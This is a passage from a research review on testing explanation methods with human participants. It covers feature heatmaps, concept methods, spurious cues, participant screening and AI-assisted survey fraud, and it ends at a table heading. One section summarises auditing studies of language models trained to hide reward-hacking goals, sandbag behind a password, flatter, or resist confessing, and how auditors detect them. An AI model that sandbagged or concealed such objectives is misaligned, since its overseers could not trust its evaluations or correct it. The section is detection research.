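The second study had 240 participants, 80 in each of three arms. Participants in the first arm saw the same kind of grid. Those in the second saw rows of counterfactual images, each row gradually altering one animal to move the network's output from one class towards the other. Those in the third saw five concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network's activations, each illustrated by pictures with highlighted regions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after exclusions.

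| Study and arm | People | All | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, grid | 43 | 73.4 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 |
| Second study, grid | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Second study, counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Second study, concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

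The overall difference between counterfactual images and the grid was not statistically significant. Counterfactual images helped people find the legs and the colour, but led more of them to think that the background mattered. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, though they corrected for the number of tests.

The grid did well partly because it showed everything the network could have used, at every level of certainty. Many participants compared the two outer columns, where a relevant attribute should differ most. They had more trouble with colour, because blue and red animals appeared in both classes. Participants who expected a relevant attribute to divide the classes perfectly mostly missed colour, while those who thought in terms of "more likely" did better.

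The counterfactual images isolated what the network used, but not perfectly. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure each attribute in the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.66 on average along a row, and the background by 0.045. Of the participants who mentioned the background, 29 had seen no change and 21 had seen one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

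People who saw concepts did worse than chance. They scored below 50 percent both on attributes the network used and on those it did not, so a habit of answering "relevant" or "irrelevant" to everything cannot explain the result. Their written answers suggest that they misread the highlights, expecting a relevant feature to light up completely and on its own. When the whole animal lit up, some concluded that the legs did not matter. Highlighting a region also cannot show whether the network used colour, shape or posture, since all three occupy the same part of the picture.

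These comparisons have some weaknesses. Sixt and colleagues excluded 9 people from the grid arm after reading their answers, but 18 from the counterfactual arm and 21 from the concept arm. Including people who misunderstood the task would probably have lowered the scores of the two explanation methods further. Accuracy on shape with the grid also rose from 74 to 93 percent between the studies, so groups of this size can differ considerably even when they see nearly the same display. Such variation could explain the small overall advantage of counterfactual images, but the poor result for concepts is far too large to be explained this way. All the studies, including pilots and software, cost about £5,000.

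### Cues that nobody mentions

Participants in the Two4Two studies had a list of five attributes to rate, but an engineer checking a new model usually has no such list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious cue correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it, like a hospital's tag on an X-ray.

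They used photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands from which a model estimates bone age. In each dataset, they added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a cue to the images of a single class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had not assigned to that class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the model then assigned to the class. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

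Normal models were essential because heatmaps often highlighted a tag that the model did not use. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, scoring visual similarity from close to 0 for two random images to 1 for identical ones. For the dog photographs and the simplest attribution method, the similarity was 0.71 with models that relied on the tag and 0.76 with models that did not. In a study with only spurious models, this method would have appeared to detect reliance on the tag.

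Two hundred people then took part in a user study with the dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model, so they were closer to the intended users than typical online workers. Adebayo and colleagues told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad (a feature attribution method), TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced an output, or no explanation. They rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

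| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject a spurious model unless they knew about the possible cues, and that even then only TCAV did. This partly supplies the test of TCAV on people that the caption experiment lacked. However, TCAV scores only the concepts that someone chooses, so a user who had never thought of tags would have no score for them.

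The median ratings are less discouraging than the conclusion. Even people who had not been warned rated spurious models one point lower than normal ones when they saw heatmaps or TCAV scores, whereas without explanations they rated both the same. A rating of 3 may mean that a participant saw nothing wrong, or saw the problem and thought it tolerable. In pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about attributes instead. Asking for a recommendation is closer to the engineer's actual decision, but it measures less directly what the person has learned about the model.

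*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues after all. It compares a method's explanations of spurious and normal models. If the explanations differ, they contain something that could reveal the cue, but a person with only one model to inspect still has to notice it.

### Planted behaviour in language models

Current work applies the same idea to language models in auditing games, where one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential example from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how developers score it) and to conceal this objective.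 Three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The group came from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI developer Anthropic. Sandbagging means that a model performs below its real ability on a test, for example so that a dangerous skill goes unnoticed. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of the same size had to identify which models sandbagged.

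To prove that a model was sandbagging and not simply weak, the red team trained it to perform fully only when the input contained a password. The password could not hint at how to solve the task. The model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password than without it on one or more tests, and the difference had to be statistically significant. This is much like changing one attribute in Two4Two, since only the password differs between the two runs. The three sound models were included to catch false alarms, and the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. Marks and colleagues had not included such decoys.

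The blue team first had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, question the models and use probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's internal activations for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three sound models and declared only one model fit for use, which was sandbagging. The probes had correctly flagged sandbagging in one model, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models, and it classified two correctly. Guessing would get two or three right. The study covered only one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to provide reliable detection rates.

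A team can play such a game only once with the same models, because afterwards it knows the answers. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI agent, a kind of simulated user, which chatted with each model and could use one additional tool. They made 56 models by planting 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in four versions each. They confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with chat alone. With the best tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue, the rate was 58 percent. Interpretability tools, which examine or alter a model's internal activations, helped with some versions and made results worse with others. Tools that produced accurate clues when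 tested separately often failed to help the agent, because it seldom used them, followed false leads or could not turn a clue into the right guess.

People can still find evidence that an agent misses. Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science Blog how it tested its audit on three models trained to sabotage work. The automated auditor exposed one of them on its own. A person who read some of the most suspicious transcripts found the evidence against the other two.

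Scoring is easiest when the planted truth is short. One of the three kinds of model in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives hints about a secret word without revealing it, and a guess at the word is either right or wrong. Behaviours such as "gets more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on" leave more room for judgment. The agent in *AuditBench* made ten guesses in each run, and another language model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour.

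### Answers that specialists hold

In many final tasks, the cases are so hard that only specialists know the answer. Researchers can then use questions that specialists have already answered and test whether lay participants reach the same answers with a model's help. This design is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the specialists. The participants understand the question but don't know enough to answer it reliably alone. The specialists take no further part until the answers are scored.

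In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had participants answer questions from two difficult existing tests by talking freely with a language model. Bowman and colleagues report that this simple strategy worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well". In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without enough software expertise direct a model to develop software. Such a project has no list of right answers, so an expert who took no part in it evaluates the result.

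The same design could screen explanation methods. One group would see a model's answers and another would see the answers with explanations. Participants are scored on whether their answers about the case are correct, so they can again do well by copying the model. An explanation has helped only if people reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting many more of the right ones, and researchers can see this only if they report the two rates separately. The specialists' answers also have to be correct, because a participant who noticed a real mistake in them would lose a point.

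### How planted truths differ from natural flaws

A planted cue is usually simpler than a natural one. Adebayo and colleagues selected models that followed a cue in at least 85 percent of cases, and each cue pointed to a single class. A hospital's classifier might rely on a scanner mark only for faint images, and might also rely on several other cues. Even among planted cues, explanations did better with the tag and the stripes than with the blurred background, which is much harder to see. A study that plants only conspicuous cues may therefore favour methods that cannot reveal subtle ones.

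Fine-tuning a language model to plant a behaviour can leave traces that reveal the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on unrelated text, and an AI agent that used them identified the purpose of the fine-tuning far better than one without access to the activations. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training, which mixes many goals and kinds of data. It recommends adding as much unrelated data as possible when planting a behaviour.

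The way researchers plant a behaviour can change which tools seem to work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behaviour through documents that described it, and others through conversations that demonstrated it. They also used a weaker and a stronger form of training against confessing. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs with the easiest combination (documents and weaker training) and in 22.2 percent with the hardest. The best tool reached 86.6 percent on the easiest models. On the hardest, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered the success rate. Screening only on the easy models would therefore have selected several tools that gave little or no benefit on the hardest ones.

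Natural flaws may not always be harder to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons its way to sandbagging might reveal this in its written reasoning, while a model trained directly to sandbag would not. But the model that reasons its way there might also resist attempts to restore its full performance, so its sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool's benefit on planted behaviours extends to natural ones.

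An answer key made by planting quirks is also incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks their original model already had, so the agent could find a real problem and get no credit for it. A participant who notices the effect of rotation in Two4Two could also get no credit.

Some researchers therefore look for natural flaws for which they already know the right answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, whose training by their developer suppresses correct facts about sensitive subjects that the models can still produce. The researchers did not plant this behaviour, but they can check the facts. Adebayo and colleagues mention a medical example, a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Researchers can use such a flaw only after someone has found it, so the flaws available for testing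 may be easier to find than those that remain undiscovered.

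## Running the study with lay participants

A participant may score high or low for reasons unrelated to the explanation. She may already know the subject, misunderstand the question, click at random or ask a chatbot. Each step of a well-run study guards against some of these problems.

### From recruitment to payment

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested heatmaps from six feature attribution methods on 1,150 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. In the proxy task, forward simulation, participants studied a few images with a classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images.

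The researchers prioritized workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" qualification, or with 10,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate above 98 percent. This keeps out many people who click through tasks without reading them. But workers with good records may still be unable to do an unfamiliar task, so the researchers then ran further checks.

After consenting, each worker did a short practice session with pictures of cats, which tested whether they could work out a classifier's rule from heatmaps. Without such a session, a low score might only mean that participants did not know how to read a heatmap. Workers then read the instructions and took a quiz, which included a question about whether the AI always predicts correctly. A participant who believes that it does will name the animal she sees, but her task is to name the animal the classifier will report.

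Colin and colleagues assigned each participant to a single arm. If the same people had tried several methods, what they learned from the first would have helped them with the second.

The main part had three rounds. In each, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs and, in most arms, heatmaps. They then predicted the outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. The five studied images stayed on the screen so that the test did not depend on memory. The researchers also included one of those five in the test as an eighth image. Its answer was still on the screen, so anyone who got it wrong was probably not paying attention.

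In some studies, participants attempt practice cases and then see the right answer. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked people to choose the age at which an imaginary American should start drawing a Social Security pension, and showed them the best age after each practice case. Such feedback corrects misunderstandings early. It also teaches the task even to people who see no explanation, so participants in every arm need the same feedback.

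### What participants already know

Many people can tell a husky from a wolf. If a husky-wolf classifier is usually right, they can predict most of its outputs by naming the animal, without learning anything about the classifier.

When the study uses invented plants, such as the dova and the kirn, participants can't rely on prior knowledge and can name the plants only by using the lesson the researchers gave them. Everyone starts with the same knowledge, and the researchers can test whether the lesson worked. But participants still bring general expectations that invented names won't remove. For example, they may assume that a plant classifier relies on the plant rather than the corner of the picture.

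Colin and colleagues used real images and dealt with prior knowledge in two other ways. For one dataset, they chose leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot tell apart and whose overall shape does not reveal the family. For the two animal datasets, they selected images so that the classifier misclassified half of them. A participant who names the right animal every time then scores 50 percent, the same as guessing.

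A drawback of this balancing is that participants see a classifier that seems to fail half the time, while its real users would mostly see it succeed. Participants' knowledge still helps, because someone who recognises a husky can notice that the classifier has called it a wolf and start looking for the reason. With an invented plant, participants can do this only if the lesson has taught them to recognise it.

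### Who is left after the checks

Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the practice session, the quiz or one of the repeated images. They analysed 723 of the 1,150 participants, or 63 percent. Lage and colleagues kept 41 percent of participants in their 2019 decision-set experiments.

The results therefore describe people who follow instructions and learn quickly. This may be acceptable in a screen, because professionals usually pay attention to their work too. But the practice session also removed people who could not use heatmaps, so the study shows only whether heatmaps help people who can already read them. A method that needs long training may look better in this study than it would in a busy hospital.

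Exclusions can also distort the comparison between arms. Suppose participants without an explanation score 75 percent on average. In the other arm, 60 of 80 participants understand the explanation and average 80 percent, while it confuses the remaining 20, who average 50 percent. The average for all 80 is 72.5 percent, so the explanation lowered scores overall. If the researchers exclude the 20 for misunderstanding the task, the average rises to 80 percent and the explanation appears to help.

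Excluding participants before they enter their arms does not cause this problem, because they have not yet seen the explanation under test. Colin and colleagues ran the practice session and quiz at that stage. They showed the repeated images later, but the answer was visible in every arm, so a confusing heatmap was less likely to make people fail. The exclusions in the Two4Two study were riskier because they depended on answers participants wrote after seeing the explanations. Researchers can limit the damage by setting the exclusion rules in advance and reporting results with and without the excluded participants.

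### What the payment rewards

A flat payment rewards speed, because a worker who finishes an eight-minute task in four minutes doubles her hourly pay. A bonus for accuracy gives her a reason to read the explanation. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from an AI system. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment and 52 a bonus, while nine mentioned neither. Most gave no reason for the amount, though a few cited the minimum wage or the platform's recommendation.

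Kaur and colleagues argue that money can become participants' main motive in such studies, whatever stakes the scenario describes. A participant playing a doctor will not lose a real patient, so payment has to substitute for that loss. Kaur and colleagues offer a framework for designing an incentive scheme, with a template for reporting it and a shared collection of schemes from published studies. They advise deciding which behaviour the study should encourage before setting the amount. Their review describes what researchers do, but does not establish whether better incentives would change which explanation method performs best.

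How a bonus is calculated matters as much as its size. It should match how the task is scored, so in bias discovery every false alarm should reduce it. Shymanski and colleagues reduced the bonus for each choice by a quarter of its maximum for every year of error, so it reached zero at four years. Errors could be as large as eight years, so a participant whose error fell from seven years to five earned nothing for the improvement.

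### Participants who answer with AI tools

Online workers can now finish studies faster, or with less effort, by asking a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured this in July and August 2025 with a five-minute survey about drones. They recruited 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States and with approval rates above 98 percent. They recorded copying and pasting, and flagged participants who admitted to using AI, who pasted at least as often as there were open questions, or who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

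Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a language model, and some people may have written their answers in another program. Even so, the gap between the platforms is too large to dismiss, and a high approval rate offers little protection on Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of the participants there also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

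Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably not written by a person, but about 16 percent of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded the work and built the tool. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* argues that an AI agent's ability to complete surveys does not prove that many people use one, and that differences among human participants may matter more.

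But Prolific has had problems too. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a Prolific study without bot protection that received many answers that seemed to come from bots. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares seven survey studies and finds a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. This share seems to depend mostly on the platform and its protections, so researchers need to measure it in their own study.

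The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. Xu and Malkin flagged four of 50 Prolific participants without this request, and none of another 50 with it. The difference could be chance, but the request is easy to add. They also asked participants at the end whether they had used AI, and promised that the answer would not affect their pay. On Mechanical Turk, 38.8 percent said yes. On Prolific nobody did, including the people whose pasting looked suspicious.

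Blocking copy and paste worked badly. On Mechanical Turk, 29.4 percent of the answers in the arm that blocked pasting were irrelevant or as short as "yes", and 13.7 percent of participants sent no keystroke data, perhaps because they had disabled the blocking script. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes instead, and adding simple open questions that people and language models answer differently. When asked for the shape of a red ball, 80.4 percent of the suspected AI users answered with "sphere" or "spherical", while most other participants said "round" or "circle". These differences will probably not last long, because a newer model or a different prompt could change the wording.

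WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends looking for clusters of nearly identical answers and for contradictions, such as someone who claims to have lived at an address for longer than they have been alive. It also suggests checking for unusually fast responses, but suspected AI users in the drone survey took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though this difference was not statistically significant. The survey's comprehension question worked better than expected. Current chatbots could all answer it, yet only 67.4 percent of suspected users got it right, compared with 90.9 percent of the rest. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users may have used AI for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the others.

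AI agents that operate a web browser could also click through a study. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them among their participants. When they tested such agents, the agents often disclosed that they were AI and declined to answer. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports that Prolific's new checks identified AI agents with 100 percent accuracy, but that figure comes from the company's internal test of its own product.

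Most of these methods detect suspicious text, but participants in heatmap studies mostly click. A participant who gives a chatbot a screenshot and clicks on the answer it suggests leaves no trace in the keystroke data. The study then measures how much the explanation helps a language model. AI use may also differ between arms, because a written explanation is easier to paste into a chatbot than a heatmap. If researchers use written answers to decide whom to exclude, as in Two4Two, a participant who doesn't understand the task can now submit a fluent account of it written by a chatbot.

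### Comparison arms

A score of 80 percent with explanations means little unless researchers also know how participants score without them. The table lists the study arms researchers can use and the effect each comparison isolates.

| Arm | What the participant sees | Compared with | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation or output | Inputs only | – | – |
| Model outputs only | Inputs and outputs | Inputs only | The effect of the outputs |
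| Placebo explanation | The same, with an explanation that has no useful content | Model outputs only | The effect of having something that looks like an explanation |
| Explanation method | The same, with the method's explanation | Placebo explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |
| Human-written explanation | The same, with a text by someone who knows the answer | Explanation method | How much a better explanation could add |

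To decide whether to use a method at all, researchers need to compare it with the model's outputs alone. The difference in results combines the effect of the explanation's content with the effect of showing any explanation. An explanation may make people look longer at the picture or take the task more seriously, and a placebo could do the same without the work of computing a real explanation. The comparison also depends on how researchers present the outputs. A sorted grid of pictures, like the one in the Two4Two study, is much harder to beat than a few random examples.

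Researchers mean different things by a placebo. In the fraud study, Amarasinghe and colleagues listed random or irrelevant features. Colin and colleagues used heatmaps of the areas that tend to catch a viewer's eye, calculated without using the classifier. Shymanski and colleagues restated what participants already knew, in sentences such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." They call these explanations placebic, a term from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work, which found in 1978 that people will accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

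A false heatmap can mislead participants, whereas a restatement is only useless. If a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow and the placebo highlights the animal, participants may do worse than with no heatmap. A real method would then beat the placebo even if participants learned nothing from it. A study with a placebo therefore also needs an arm that shows only the model's outputs.

The arm with human-written explanations shows how much a good explanation can improve scores on the task. In the planted-feature study, a researcher could write, "This classifier looks for the stamp in the corner." If participants who read this sentence still fail to tick "stamp", the problem lies in the questions or the lesson, and no explanation method could do well. The writer has to know what the model relies on, which is easy with a planted feature and difficult otherwise. *ALMANACS* (2023),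 a benchmark for explanations of language models, warns that when a model is usually right, a text can help people predict its answers just by explaining the correct ones, even if the writer knows nothing about the model's internals.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, participants see the explanation while they predict the model's output. But many explanations reveal the output. LIME's display, for instance, can include its own estimate of the output, so participants only have to read the number. A written explanation that praises the acting in a film reveals that the model classified the review as positive.

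Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the study in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to prevent this. Participants saw explanations for one set of examples and made predictions for another. Hase and Bansal also measured participants' accuracy before showing them any explanations. They showed equal numbers of right and wrong outputs of each class and made participants answer every question. If people could skip questions, a method that explains only a few easy cases would look good.

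The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, so they were not quite lay people. They predicted whether one neural network would classify a film review as positive, or whether another would classify a person's income as above $50,000. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, made predictions, studied the same examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with its output and predicted the output for an altered version. They did this twice, the second time with an explanation of the original output.

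Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found two clear improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71 percent. Explanations that compared the input with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. Combining all the methods had no clear effect. For one film review, a method called Anchor attributed a positive output to the word "bittersweet", but the altered review replaced that word with "teary", so the explanation did not apply to the version participants were asked about.

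These results are weak evidence for either method. The two main tables hold 20 comparisons, all drawn from the same responses, and at the usual threshold about one in 20 would appear significant by chance. Participants also always answered without explanations first. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but Colin and colleagues object that people may improve because they see the same examples and questions again. A separate group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much people improve from repetition alone.

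Students also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system had reached its output. LIME and the combination of methods received the highest ratings, though the combination had not clearly helped anyone. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income was similar. Hase and Bansal point out that this does not prove ratings are unrelated to accuracy, but researchers who only ask people whether an explanation is good may choose the wrong method.

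Later work treats leakage in other ways. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a measure for written explanations that accounts for how much an explanation reveals about the output. *ALMANACS* also makes the test questions differ systematically from the examples, so that guessing from similar cases is not enough. Colin and colleagues chose the most direct solution and removed all explanations from the test.

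### The utility score

Colin and colleagues summarise each method with a utility score. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for a new image x. Let ψᴷ(x) be the prediction of a participant who has studied K images with explanations, and ψ⁰(x) the prediction of one who has studied the same images without them. The utility after K images is

Utility-K = P(ψᴷ(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁰(x) = f(x)),

where P is the share of test images for which the prediction matches the output. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. K is 5, 10 and 15 in the three rounds, and the overall score combines them.

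Participants who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 percent of the husky and wolf classifier's outputs in the three rounds, an average of 82.5 percent. Participants without heatmaps scored 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 percent, an average of 61.6 percent. The utility of Grad-CAM is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34.

Because the score is a ratio, it depends on how hard the task is without help. The highest possible score for huskies and wolves is 100 / 61.6 = 1.62. For the leaves, where participants without heatmaps averaged 75.2 percent, it is 1.33, so Grad-CAM's score of 1.34 would be impossible there. The scores can rank methods on one dataset, but a method that scores 1.34 on one dataset has not necessarily helped more than a method that scores 1.13 on another.

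### Where heatmaps helped and where they failed

Each dataset represented a different use. The classifier of huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and participants had to detect this bias. The leaf classifier seemed to use the veins or the edge of the leaf, so participants had to learn a strategy that lay people do not know. In the third dataset, the classifier had confused many pictures of red foxes and kit foxes, and participants had to understand these failures. About 30 people remained in each arm for each dataset. In the table, an asterisk marks a method that did significantly better than no explanation.

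| Arm | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

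SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly on two datasets. Saliency was among the worst for huskies and wolves and among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that Saliency works well for fine details such as veins but is hard to read on large areas such as a snowy background, which it breaks up into scattered dots. A researcher who screened the methods with only one of these datasets would have chosen differently depending on which one it was.

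They also conclude from the placebo that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The scores of 0.95 and 0.94 fit this, but the 1.02 for leaves does not, and with about 30 people per arm, differences this small could be due to chance. The placebo is better evidence that the successful heatmaps did more than hold people's attention.

No method helped participants with the foxes. Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox heatmaps were less faithful to the classifier, using a standard computed measure, or more complex, but neither explained the failure. Utility was lower when the heatmaps highlighted similar areas in the two classes. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the participant still does not know what about the ears matters. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets, and the fox dataset may differ from the other two in other ways.

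If heatmaps fail because they do not show what the classifier detects, concept-based explanations should do better. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested this in *CRAFT* with the same procedure. Their method finds recurring visual concepts in the classifier's activations, then shows typical examples of each and where it appears in the image. It scored 1.53 for huskies and wolves and 1.15 for leaves, higher than any heatmap. For foxes, it scored 0.87 and ACE, an older concept-based method, scored 0.78, both lower than every heatmap and the placebo.

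The result for foxes counts against the simple version of the explanation. The concepts may not have captured the relevant detail. The classifier's mistakes may also have no common cause that anyone could learn from 15 pictures, in which case no explanation of this kind would help.

The comparison between CRAFT and the heatmaps also has a weakness. Fel and colleagues give exactly the same figures for the earlier arms as Colin and colleagues, so they compared new participants with people who had taken part earlier. Colin and colleagues regard reusing earlier results as an advantage of the procedure, because researchers can add a method without repeating the whole study. This saves money but assumes that the two groups of workers are alike. Given what Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, a researcher who added a method today would also need to recruit a new baseline group.

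### Placebic and actionable explanations

Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people notice that an explanation is empty. They recruited 189 people on Prolific and divided them equally among three groups, which received no explanations, placebic (empty) explanations, or what they call actionable explanations, which add information people can use. One actionable explanation was that a person with a long life ahead should start drawing the pension later to increase the monthly payments. Participants completed ten practice cases, then ten test cases without explanations. The table gives the average error per choice, in years.

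| Arm | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people given placebic ones. Their errors were not significantly smaller than those of people given no explanations (p = 0.073), but their bonuses were significantly larger (p = 0.036). The benefit over no explanation is therefore less certain than the study's abstract suggests. An earlier study by the same group, using chess puzzles, also found that actionable explanations worked better than placebic ones.

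Shymanski and colleagues report that placebic explanations were statistically equivalent to no explanation, but they counted any difference of less than half a year as equivalent. Actionable explanations differed from no explanation by only 0.35 years, so this standard is too loose to rule out a placebic effect of similar size.

The researchers wrote the actionable explanations themselves, based on the pension calculator that supplied the right answers. These explanations are therefore more like those in the human-written arm than the output of an explanation method. Even so, they reduced the average error by only about 12 percent compared with no explanation. An automatic method tested on this task could probably show only a small benefit, and the study would need many more participants to detect it.

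Participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were placebic or actionable. Individual participants who made smaller errors tended to rate the explanations as more helpful, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. The test errors did differ between the two kinds, so a researcher who had asked only for ratings would have lacked the evidence needed to decide which explanations to take forward.

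## Filtering candidates with simulated users

A researcher with forty explanation methods cannot test them all on lay participants, but can first check whether each method's explanations contain the information the task requires. Suppose participants have to say whether a model used the buyer's postcode. If the explanation looks the same whether or not the model used the postcode, nobody can answer from the explanation. Training a simulated user to do the task from the explanations can detect this problem.

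### Training a program on what participants would see

Chen and colleagues call their version SimEvals, for simulated evaluations. The researcher supplies a dataset, a type of model to explain and a rule that gives the right answer to each question. In forward simulation, the right answer is the model's output. The evaluation has three steps:

1. The researcher generates many questions, each containing the information a participant would see. One question might contain a person's age, education and working hours, with the weight that LIME gives to each.
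2. The simulated user, itself a machine-learning model, trains on some of these questions and their right answers. This corresponds to the practice phase of a study with people.
3. The simulated user answers new questions. Its accuracy measures how well the information predicts the right answer.

The researcher trains a separate simulated user for each explanation method and one for the baseline without explanations.

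Some earlier programs used explanations by following a rule a researcher had written, such as always changing the feature with the largest weight. An explanation method could then fail because the rule was bad. A trained program instead learns how to use the explanation, but it may also learn to answer without it.

Chen and colleagues had to prevent this in their counterfactual task, which asked whether a model's output would rise if the second of two features increased. They generated the data from the function

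g(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − a)² − (x₂ − b)²,

and reversed its sign half the time. With the sign as written, increasing x₂ raises the output when x₂ is below b and lowers it when x₂ is above b. A simulated user that saw only one model could memorise where the output rises. The researchers therefore trained 10,000 models, one for each question, with new random values of a and b each time.

In the third task, the simulated user had to say whether a model's training data contained a particular error. In about half the datasets, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age, an error that careless handling of missing values might cause. One case reveals little about whether the training data contains the error, so the researchers varied the number of cases with explanations in each question from one to 1,000.

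### How the rankings compared with people's results

For forward simulation, Chen and colleagues used Hase and Bansal's published human results for the income data. They recruited 80 Mechanical Turk workers for each of the other two tasks, 20 per arm. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. SHAP is a feature attribution method, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, so people can read its explanation directly from the model.

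The table gives accuracy in percent. The "least" and "most" columns refer to the number of training questions for forward simulation (16 and 1,000) and the counterfactual task (4 and 1,000), and to the number of cases per question for the data error (1 and 1,000).

| Task | Explanation | Simulated user, least | Simulated user, most | People |
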